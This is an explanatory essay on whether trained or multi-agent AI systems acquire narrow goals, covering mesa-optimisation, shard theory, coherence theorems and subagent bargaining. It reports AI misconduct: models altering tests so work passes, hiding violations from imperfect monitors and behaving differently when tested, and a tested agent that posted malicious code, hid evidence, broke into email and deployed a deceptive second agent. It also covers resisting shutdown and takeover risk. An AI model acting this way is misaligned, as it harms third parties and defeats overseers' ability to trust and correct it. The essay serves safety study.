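Inchul Yum has argued that easier control could make AI more dangerous overall, because it also helps people with bad intentions. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that many of the harms on Yum's list, such as wider surveillance, would be possible anyway. He says Yum would need to show that the added risk of misuse outweighs the reduction in the risk of losing control of an AI.

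A written goal can also fail in a situation that its author never imagined. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a language agent running a seabed-mining submarine, out of contact with people, that discovers an intelligent species harmed by the mining. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit a real danger that the agent would keep mining, though they think a person might do the same.

### The estimated reduction in risk

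Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimated how much language agents would help by revising figures from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He had divided the route from human-level general AI to catastrophe into steps and estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones. The table shows his figures beside their two revised sets, which they offered as illustrations.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
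|---|---|---|---|
| Systems unlikely to seek power are much harder to build than similarly capable ones without that safeguard | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four steps | about 0.1 | about 0.0005 | about 0.019 |

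Carlsmith's total is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.0988, or about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reduced the first two figures because a written goal is easier to get right, and the third because people could read a dangerous plan and stop it. The total falls about 200-fold, to 0.05%, in the first example and about fivefold, to 1.9%, in the second. Overall, they judge the reduction to be roughly tenfold.

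The larger reduction requires great confidence in a single assumption. All three lower figures depend on the stored text recording what the agent is really pursuing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it does not, and that Carlsmith's original figures would then apply. The average risk is

0.2 × 9.88% + 0.8 × 0.05% ≈ 2.0%,

so the 200-fold reduction shrinks to about fivefold. A 20% chance that developers choose some other design would have the same effect. The totals also cover every kind of dangerous power-seeking, so they do not measure how much a written goal reduces fixation in particular.

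### Goals that the text does not record

The model inside the agent might have learned goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future GPT-10 that plans the Valentine's Day party to secretly serve another purpose. Their own paper contains an early sign of the problem. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but the model also explained how to steal without getting caught, as if it had learned to be helpful regardless of harm.

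They doubted that a model could use an agent in this way. They argued that nobody tells the model its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and lacks information about how each answer would steer the agent. Its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could follow a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. They also suggested having an older, less capable model check each plan for danger.

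Since 2024, AI companies have increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models on whole agent tasks. For example, a model might take dozens of steps to repair a program and receive a reward if the repaired program passes its tests. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these outcome rewards from process rewards, which score each step, and notes that outcome rewards have less effect on the steps in between.

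Training of this kind weakens Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case in several ways. It brings back the reward formula they hoped to avoid. The agent's stored goal may be to repair a program, while training rewarded passing the tests, which a model can sometimes do by changing the tests. A model that has practised thousands of agent tasks has also had many chances to learn how its answers affect what an agent does. It doesn't need secret notes to pursue a goal consistently, because the agent's software calls the same weights at every step. If the model has learned to prioritise passing tests too highly, it will do so in each new call.

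This does not show that the trained models have open-ended goals, since each training task still ends. The agent's plans and actions also remain visible, so a person or another program can catch a model that plans to alter the tests. How well this works depends on whether the written plans reflect the model's real reasons. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that the reasoning GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 wrote sometimes omitted a hint in the question that had influenced their answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar questions on GPT-4 and did not find the problem, but this was before companies began training models this way on a large scale.

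A commenter on an online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper similarly questioned how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture. People plan with everything stored in their brains as well as what they write down. A language agent also draws on far more than its file, because the model's weights affect how it interprets every sentence in the file.

### Lessons from human organisations

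Xian and colleagues look to human organisations for ways to divide work among agents. In one of their examples, an agent that chooses and operates every software tool itself needs a very capable model, which they say raises the chance of misaligned behaviour. Separate agents could instead plan the work, find information and check the results. The agent that deals with the user could then run on a simpler model, and people could more easily trace a failure to the agent responsible. Other agents could act as safety guards or compliance officers and criticise what the working agents do.

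They call an organisational principle constructive if it improves average performance over a set of tasks:

E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)].

Here *S* is the system, *R* measures its performance, *H* is the new principle and *H*₀ is the one it replaces. Adding agents also means there are more to monitor, and Xian and colleagues note that decentralised agent systems are considerably easier to manipulate than a single model, partly because one defective component can affect the rest. They argue from examples and research on human organisations, and do not test whether their designs keep agents within their limits.

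Xian and colleagues aim for reliability, which is different from preventing fixation. A team that pursued a narrow goal more reliably could satisfy the inequality if *R* measured progress towards that goal. One of their suggestions might encourage such narrow pursuit. Organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents are preoccupied with failure, and Xian and colleagues propose a version of this principle for agents that write software. Developers would give the highest reward when the whole program runs successfully, and reduce or drop rewards for individual steps. This would favour working programs but also give the agents more freedom to reach that result in ways their designers did not intend.

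## The view that training, not architecture, produces narrow goals

Rewarding a system for a result does not determine which goal it acquires in training. Some researchers think narrow goals arise for this reason, and that distributing a system's decisions over many parts does little to control which goal it acquires.

The argument starts from the fact that training changes a system according to what it does, not why it does it. Several different goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour, so training may produce a system that pursues a proxy, something simpler that happened to accompany the intended goal. Once the system is capable enough, or its surroundings change, it can find ways to satisfy the proxy that no longer serve the intended goal.

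### How a proxy replaces the intended goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically and earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, they go to different places. An agent that learned to seek red things would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, because the designers rewarded the right thing. The racing boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* is instead a case of reward misspecification.

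Designers could add blue doors to the training mazes, but other ambiguities are harder to remove. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. A careful observer could tell from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp, but training still wouldn't favour either agent, because both earn the same reward.

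Hubinger and colleagues offer several informal reasons why training might favour a proxy. Many more wrong goals than right ones fit the training data, so some of the wrong ones will probably be simpler than the intended goal. A proxy can also save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip the calculation. A proxy may also be quicker to learn, because an agent that pursues it has to understand how its actions affect the proxy, while an agent that pursues the intended goal may also have to understand how the proxy affects that goal.

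A proxy causes no trouble as long as pursuing it also serves the intended goal. A robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible will keep a house clean, until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. A robot whose goal is to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust may empty a potted plant. A more capable robot is more likely to find such shortcuts.

Both robots are single-minded because Hubinger and colleagues chose goals with no stopping point. The red-seeking agent also has the wrong goal, but it could stop at the first red object. The argument so far explains how a system might acquire a wrong goal, but something more is needed to make that goal narrow and endless.

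### The squiggle maximiser

A revised version of the paperclip story assumes that the AI develops a narrow goal. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* defines a squiggle maximiser as a hypothetical AI that values something people would consider almost worthless, such as the number of paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles in the universe. According to Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer*, many people took the original story to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he meant an AI whose makers gave it a different goal, but whose internal processes converged on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans.

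The revision matters because people could fix a badly worded instruction by rewording it, but rewording does not help if training has already given the system a goal unrelated to the instruction. Human appetites are a mild parallel. A taste for sweetness once led people to ripe fruit, and now they make sweeteners with almost no energy.

A reader of GreaterWrong's *paperclip maximizer* asked whether every superintelligence that acquires the wrong goal in training must be a squiggle maximiser. The argument about proxies does not imply this, because the learned goal could be broad or one that the system can finish. Some of the gloomiest forecasts do not depend on squiggle maximisers either. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence would very likely have goals, that they would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethally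 dangerous. Their argument applies equally to a superintelligence with a dozen wrong goals and to one with a single wrong goal.

### Systems that learn to search

Hubinger and colleagues turned the worry about unintended goals into a technical account of what training might produce inside a network. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

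The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that earn more reward. The network it produces usually need not be an optimiser itself, but training might find one that does its own searching. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, or more plainly, it is a learned optimiser. The term refers to the whole network, not to a small agent within it, so a network can be a learned optimiser even if its computation is spread over millions of weights.

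Their reason for expecting learned optimisers is that search copes well with variety. They model an environment with *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Training has a total of *P* units of optimisation effort. It can use this effort to tune a separate response for each situation, or to build a search procedure that works in all of them. If a search procedure of strength *x* costs *f*(*x*) to build, the optimisation behind each response is

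(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 10,000 and, purely for illustration, *f*(*x*) is *x*². The best value of *x* is then *N*/2, for up to 200 kinds of situation. With 20 kinds, search supplies 10 of the 505 units behind each response. With 100 kinds, it supplies 50 of 125. With 200 kinds, it supplies all 100, so the best allocation puts all the training effort into search.

Under the model, the tasks people choose for training may affect whether a network learns to search. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that Drexler's approach of building many specialised services might make this less likely, because each service would train on a narrower range of tasks. General-purpose language models, by contrast, train on a wide range of tasks.

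Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model and acknowledged that they had no precise definition of an optimiser for checking whether a given network was one. They also assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they said search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

### What the design contributes

The 2019 account emphasises training but also gives architecture a substantial role. A table that stores the right output for every input cannot be a learned optimiser, however long it is trained. For more realistic systems, Hubinger and colleagues listed features that could make learned optimisers more or less likely. Some also affect whether a learned optimiser would pursue a proxy.

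| Feature | Chance of a learned optimiser | Chance that it pursues a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure towards simple solutions | Higher, because a search procedure is a compact way to produce complex behaviour | Higher, because some proxy is usually simpler than the intended goal |
| Greater capacity | Higher, because training can find more kinds of algorithm | Lower in one respect, because the network can represent a complicated goal more accurately |
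| Penalty on computing time | Lower, because searching takes time | Higher, because a proxy saves calculation |
| Memory between steps | Higher, because the network can store partial results and continue | No clear prediction |
| Built-in search | Lower, because the network has less need to develop its own | Lower, if designers can specify or train the objective directly |

Architectures are hard to rank by safety. The penalty on computing time, for example, discourages search, but any search that does develop is more likely to pursue a proxy for the intended goal. If designers build search in, they can train a separate part to predict the reward and have the search use its predictions, but those predictions may still be wrong in situations unlike the training data.

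Today's language models have moved towards some of the conditions in the table. A transformer can do only a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, which should limit search. A reasoning model gets round this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. A language agent also keeps notes between calls, through the program around the network. By the 2019 reasoning, both additions make learned optimisation more likely, but this inference from theory needs evidence from trained systems.

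None of the features in the table is simply being distributed across several parts or agents. Two steps of the argument hold for any architecture. Training selects agents by their behaviour, even if a company trains ten of them together and rewards the team's result. And if every door in the data is red, connecting the system's parts differently adds no information about whether the reward was for doors or for redness.

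Training data can leave the goal ambiguous in any system, but the later steps depend more on design. Architecture is one source of inductive bias, so it helps determine which goal the system learns. For example, a network that picks up shapes more readily than colours is more likely to learn to seek doors. Architecture also affects whether the network can search for unusual ways to satisfy its goal, and the surrounding program determines which of them it can carry out.

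### Many values instead of one

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, contradicts the idea that training is likely to produce a single proxy. In this theory, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but the agent doesn't necessarily seek reward. An agent in the maze may have turned towards a red patch, followed a wall and slowed down near a door frame just before it got its reward. Training strengthens all three tendencies, each in situations like the one where it was active. The trained agent has many such tendencies, called shards, whose strength depends on the context and which together determine what it does.

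Human beings are the main example in both the theory and the 2019 account of learned optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a training process that selected organisms for passing on their genes. Evolution produced people who can search for plans, and who often use that ability to pursue other things, such as a life without children. This is good evidence that a learned goal can differ from what the process selected for. But people ended up caring about food, resources, community, mating and much else, so the example supports the prediction of a wrong goal much better than the prediction of a narrow one.

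A model's training may be less varied than a human life, however. A child gets hungry, lonely, tired and curious, and none of these feelings dominates all the time. If a model is rewarded for months for passing software tests, training may strengthen one tendency far more often than the rest. This is consistent with shard theory, in which the strength of each shard depends on what training reinforced. The theory gives a reason to expect several values, but their strengths could be very unequal.

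### Selection against fanatics

The pseudonymous writer titotal goes further and argues that training selects against "fanatical AI", titotal's term for a system that tries by any means to make one fixed number as high as possible. Most training makes small changes to a system and keeps those that help, so it tends to find a good enough strategy near where it started. Computing costs also discourage searching for the best possible strategy.

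People also remove systems that behave badly. In titotal's example, an AI that runs a paint factory discovers that cutting off a security guard's arm produces a splash of red, which briefly raises its count of red paint. Its owners then shut it down. Killing everyone might let it make as much paint as it could, but any less successful attempt at violence gets it deleted. An AI that improves by trial and error would have to cross this "deletion valley" before it could benefit from violence.

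A fanatical AI is also a poor product. If a moderate AI is asked which shopfront colour customers like best, it spends a few days on the question and recommends light green. A fanatical AI spends a year on simulations to find a shade that is 2% more appealing. If its owners switch from red paint to blue, the fanatical AI has to resist the change and will probably be caught, while a moderate AI accepts the new goal and receives the upgrade.

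Titotal's argument assumes that AI improves fairly slowly and that taking over the world is hard. It concerns total fanaticism, and it leaves room for a good deal of other bad behaviour. An AI can still benefit from small violations that nobody notices, and an owner such as a dictator might reward violence at every stage. Deletion is a weaker protection against cheating than against fanaticism.

The main difficulty is that people can delete a system only for behavior they observe. A system that would never kill anyone and a system that would kill only if it were sure to succeed may behave identically until the second is sure. Titotal replies that a general rule against killing is simpler than a rule with an exception for killing everybody, so training is more likely to produce the general rule. Hubinger and colleagues also appeal to simplicity, but to predict that a system will learn a wrong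 goal. Whether simplicity helps or harms depends on what is simple for a particular network, which neither side had measured.

### The cost of a replaceable goal

Beren Millidge argues in "Orthogonality is expensive" that in many trained systems, the goal cannot be swapped without affecting the rest of the system. The squiggle story, in which a very capable mind has an arbitrary goal, treats the goal as a separate part. An agent with separate parts for modelling the world, scoring outcomes and planning could take on a new goal and plan for it. Many reinforcement-learning agents instead learn directly which action to take in each situation. Their knowledge and goal develop together, so an agent trained for one reward may perform very badly under another.

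The reactions a chess program learns by practising to win would be little use if its owner wanted it to lose as quickly as possible. A program that searches through possible moves could simply reverse the scores it gives them. But searching takes time at every move, whereas trained reactions need little computation once training is finished. Millidge expects different architectures to strike different balances between efficiency and the ability to take on any goal.

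This makes some squiggle maximisers less likely, since a system made of trained reactions would struggle to pursue an unfamiliar goal skilfully. This effect weakens as the work becomes more varied. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, varied work favours search over trained reactions, and a system that searches can apply its ability to more goals.

One reader replied to Millidge that a system might begin with a useful goal that shifts slightly as the system becomes more capable, so things could go wrong without anyone putting an arbitrary goal into a finished mind. If goals compatible with human life are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, almost any shift could be disastrous.

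Whether a small error is enough to prevent a good outcome depends on how people's needs combine. Suppose a good outcome has twenty independent features, and a system learns each correctly with 95% probability. The chance of a good outcome is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if every feature is essential, but about 99.97% if any fifteen are enough. The pessimistic reply assumes something close to the first case, which is plausible for necessities such as breathable air but less so for many other things people value.

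Even in the first case, the system could cause a disaster without being single-minded, because it could give weight to nineteen of the features and neglect the twentieth.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

More recently, researchers have worried about proxy goals that earn more reward in training than the intended goal does. In the maze, seeking doors and seeking red things earned equal reward. But if a grader makes mistakes, a model that aims to please the grader can earn more than one that aims to help. Suppose the grader misjudges 5 tasks in 100, rewarding a wrong answer and rejecting the right one. A perfectly helpful model is rewarded on 95 tasks, while a model that has learned the grader's errors is rewarded on all 100.

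Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. In a September 2026 statement that 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), he described a long-standing theoretical worry that an agent trained with reinforcement learning might undermine human control, seek power and hide its actions in pursuit of goals that correlate with reward but not with what people want. He considered recent incidents public evidence that the danger was no longer merely theoretical.

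He repeated the warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, citing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He put the chance at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, summarises the reasoning behind the alarm, which is that training gives models an incentive to get high scores instead of teaching them to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

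Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested earlier in the year. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. It then hid the evidence from the software's maintainer, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the change. Within the task, this looks very much like single-minded pursuit, because the agent sacrificed honesty and other people's security to succeed. But the challenge had an end, and nothing in the incident suggests that the agent wanted anything beyond it.

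A goal of scoring well could be bounded or endless. A model might want only to pass the current test, or it might want as much reward as possible over the long term, which would give it a reason to take control of the grading. Both models could earn the same scores in training, so here too the scores would not be enough to tell which goal a model had.

Penalties for breaking rules may not solve the problem. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose it when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. For example, suppose success is worth 1, and an agent succeeds 50% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time by breaking them. If the monitor catches 20% of violations and the penalty is 1, breaking the rules earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average, against 0.5 for obeying them. Obeying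 would earn more only if the penalty exceeded 2. If the agent then learned to hide 95% of its violations from the monitor, the penalty would have to exceed 8.

Testing a model for such habits is also becoming harder. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can detect when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of a good goal.

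Researchers who share the concern disagree about how bad things already are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most language models of the time to be pretty well aligned but was very worried about later ones. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for known cheats to help for the next few generations of models, according to the introduction to *Paul Christiano*, his interview with Patel (2026). He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

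Dividing the system into more agents would not correct a faulty grader. If developers reward a whole team for fooling the grader, training can strengthen whatever habits helped each agent do so, including a reviewer's habit of approving bad work. A separate monitor gives better protection if developers keep its verdicts out of the reward, because training then puts no direct pressure on the agents to evade it. That pressure would return if developers responded to the monitor's alarms by retraining the agents until the alarms stopped.

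## The view that many parts come to act as one agent

Some theorists expect that as a team of agents with different goals becomes more capable, it will come to choose as a single agent would, even if its builders divided it on purpose. Conflict among the parts wastes opportunities, and whoever improves the system has a reason to remove that waste. The argument starts with the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause.

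### Paying to go in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a scholar in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The scholar would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. The scholar would prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it brings more prestige for only slightly less money. But the scholar prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each switch. After three switches, the scholar is back at the original offer and $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

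A scholar who knew the dean's plans could escape this money pump. The third trade leads back to the full professorship, so it makes sense to refuse the second and remain an assistant professor. Gustafsson therefore describes another version that also works on people who plan ahead. The dean first offers to settle the full professorship at once for a fee of $20. If the scholar refuses, the dean offers the associate professorship. If the scholar refuses that too, they have a free choice between the assistant and full professorships.

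At that last stage, the scholar would choose to be an assistant professor. Expecting this, the scholar would accept the associate professorship one stage earlier. Expecting that, the scholar pays the $20 at the start, because they prefer the full professorship to the associate one even after the fee. The scholar could have had the full professorship for free by refusing both offers and then choosing it.

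### From consistent choices to a utility function

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes coherence theorems as results showing that an agent must be consistent in some respect or suffer some penalty. In a central example, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles fit maximising expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions. Completeness means that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third prize into both gambles never changes which one the agent prefers. Continuity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers a gamble between A and C to B when A is likely enough, and prefers B to the gamble when C is likely enough.

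Gustafsson offers money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and something close to one for continuity. Arbital concludes that whatever process makes an AI very capable will probably remove the self-defeating behaviour that people can spot, so the AI will look to us as if it has a consistent utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that these arguments reveal a pressure towards goal-directedness.

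One common criticism is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that scores 1 for whatever the system actually does and 0 for everything else. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) avoids this problem by letting the utility function score only the final state of the world. Suppose a system can move to any state at any time but always stays where it is. It ends in state A if it starts there and in state B if it starts there, although it could have reached either. Only a function that scores every final state equally fits this behaviour. The theorem does not require anyone to exploit the system, but it covers only a world without uncertainty. It also matters mainly for systems that choose actions for their distant results, and the proof does not show that capable systems will do so.

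### A committee with vetoes

A system can avoid money pumps without having a utility function. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that changes its pizza only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. Nobody can pump money out of it, because it never accepts a change that makes a member worse off. Wentworth argues that such a committee, in which each member has a utility function, can represent any set of non-circular preferences.

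His main real-world example was a financial market. Traders exchange goods only when neither expects to lose, so a market is hard to exploit. But the market's overall holdings depend on each trader's wealth, which depends on past trades, so no single utility function describes the market. If capable AI systems could work like this, they would not have to become a single maximiser.

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that a committee that never accepts a loss can still miss gains, and that its members have a reason to fix this by making a contract.

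Suppose a paperclip agent and a staple agent run a factory together. Each measures success in tonnes of its own product per day, and either can veto a change.

| Option | Paperclip agent | Staple agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X, specialise in paperclips | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Y, specialise in staples | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fair coin flip between X and Y | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The staple agent vetoes X and the paperclip agent vetoes Y, so the factory stays as it is. No utility function fits these choices. Both agents would accept a change from the status quo to 1.1 tonnes of each product, so the new output would need a higher utility than the status quo. But the committee would not swap either of these for X, or X for either of them, so all three would need the same utility.

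Both agents accept the coin flip, because 1.5 is more than 1. The committee has then made the same choice as an agent that maximises the total, which rises from 2 to 3. If a new plan offered 1.4 tonnes of each product, the total would be 2.8 and both agents would still prefer the flip. At 1.6 tonnes of each, the total would be 3.2 and both would switch to the new plan.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the two share a pizza and get a series of chances to change its topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth ranks anchovy below both and Lorell ranks it above both. Wentworth therefore vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that over 100 evenings they have 10 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and, on other evenings, 20 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They sign a contract under which Wentworth always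 accepts the swap to anchovy and Lorell accepts the swap to pepperoni half the time. On average, they eat anchovy as often as before and have pepperoni instead of mushroom on 10 evenings, which both prefer.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this can improve any committee whose vetoes block such a chain. A committee with no such improvement left to make already chooses like a utility maximiser.

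### Why efficient bargains maximise a weighted sum

A bargain is efficient if no alternative would help one member without hurting another. Under certain conditions, every efficient bargain maximises

*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where each *u* is a member's expected utility and each *w* is a weight of zero or more.

The reason is geometric. Each option in the factory is a point on a graph, with the paperclip agent's utility on one axis and the staple agent's on the other. Lotteries between two options make every point on the straight line between them available, so the available points form a region with no dents in its edge. An efficient bargain lies on the outer edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. In the factory, the line from X to Y is *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 3, so the weights are equal. If Y produced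 6 tonnes of staples instead of 3, the line would be 2*u*₁ + *u*₂ = 6, and a tonne of paperclips would count twice as much as a tonne of staples.

This holds only if each member maximises expected utility and the members can use lotteries, agree on the probabilities and keep to the deal. Members who disagree about the probabilities may prefer to bet against each other, and the weights then shift over time towards whoever predicts better.

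John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem gives the same formula. As *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) states it, if the alternatives involve risk and both the individuals and society maximise expected utility, society can respect unanimous preferences only by ranking alternatives by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem assumes that the group already maximises expected utility, so it cannot show that a group will come to do so.

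### One agent with several goals

The merged factory acts as one agent, but it values both paperclips and staples. A merger of a hundred agents with different goals could value a hundred different things. So even if competent systems do become unified, their unity is no reason to expect narrow goals. Merging also adds no values that the members lacked, so if neither factory agent cares about people, the merged agent will not either.

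A member can also end up with a weight of zero. Plan X is efficient because any option that would benefit the staple agent would leave the paperclip agent worse off. Staples count in the factory's decisions only because the staple agent has a veto.

Merging can even make behaviour more single-minded if the members' utilities are linear. Suppose the factory has ten machines, each of which makes one tonne of either product per day. One product will soon become 10% easier to make, and both agents think it equally likely to be either. If they always split the machines evenly, each expects

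5 × (1.1 + 1) / 2 = 5.25 tonnes.

If they agree to put all ten machines on whichever product becomes easier, each expects half of 11 tonnes, or 5.5. Both prefer that deal, and the factory then makes only one product. If each extra tonne mattered less to them, as with a utility of ln(1 + tonnes), each agent's expected utility would be about 1.83 under the even split and 1.24 under the all-or-nothing deal, so both would keep the split.

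Dealing with others can broaden a goal as well. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects its programmers to switch it off. A promise to look after them would not be credible, because the maximiser would break it once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires, and makes its code easier to inspect. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

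In this account, an agent changes its goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no such reason to change. Miller and colleagues expect the largest changes among many evenly matched rivals, but the AIs in that scenario end up with goals suited to surviving the competition, and those goals may not include human welfare.

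### Whether capable agents need complete preferences

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that none of the theorems people cite proves that an agent that fails to maximise expected utility risks choosing a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about such strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Money pumps also involve such strategies, but they are arguments rather than theorems, and someone can reject their assumptions.

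Thornley mainly challenges the axiom of completeness. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

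An agent with a gap could fall into a money pump by swapping the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Thornley proposes to prevent this with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy and has given up the egg will keep the album. Keeping it does not go against the agent's preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

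Gustafsson would reject this policy, since he holds that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. Thornley's position is stronger for AI, because engineers could build a machine that keeps a record of the options it has turned down, whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, answers the argument about missed gains. He proves that an agent can keep gaps in its preferences without accepting sure losses or passing up sure gains, if it compares whole plans and breaks ties by avoiding plans that were worse than an earlier alternative. He compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will go, but it would have been just as willing to walk to the water.

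Gaps may partly close when the agent meets options it had never considered, though Petersen proves a limit on how much they can close. Thornley hopes to use such gaps to build agents that willingly shut down when someone presses a button, so the dispute affects a practical safety proposal.

The coin flip is also less compelling for one agent with preferential gaps than for a committee. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) proposes that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The factory committee breaks this rule, because it prefers the flip to the status quo but prefers neither X nor Y to the status quo. Lederman shows that, for a sufficiently rich set of options, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both this rule and independence. An agent that followed the rule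 would not prefer the flip, so it would have no reason to merge its goals in this way.

### What can prevent a bargain

Even agents that would gain from merging may fail to agree. After the coin lands, the losing agent in the factory gets nothing and would rather return to the status quo, so something has to enforce the deal. A contract covering every possible situation would also take a lot of effort to write. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue in *More is Less* (2023) that people sometimes deliberately leave a foreseeable event out of a contract. Including the event leaves less to argue about if it happens, but its terms become a reference point that can make renegotiation harder if other events occur.

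Private information causes further losses. If the factory followed the highest reported total, the paperclip agent could claim that X was worth 4 to it and get its way without a coin flip. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that such losses can be unavoidable. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an object, and each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without an outside subsidy, even the best voluntary trading rule loses about 16% of the possible gains, because it misses trades in which the buyer values the object only slightly more than the seller does.

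Such obstacles seem to matter in real markets. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that most economists do not think a single utility function can summarise most markets. If Wentworth and Lorell's argument is right, somebody could profit by arranging the missing contracts, so they ask why those economists have not become rich by doing so. One possible answer is the cost of making the contracts.

These obstacles are weaker inside a single AI system. Wentworth and Lorell point out that its parts don't need to negotiate, because a designer or a training process can set their preferences in advance. For example, a company can train away disagreements among ten agents by rewarding them for their joint result. Separate systems with rival owners would have to reveal private information and enforce their agreements, so they have more reason to remain separate.

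### Coalitions that stay coalitions

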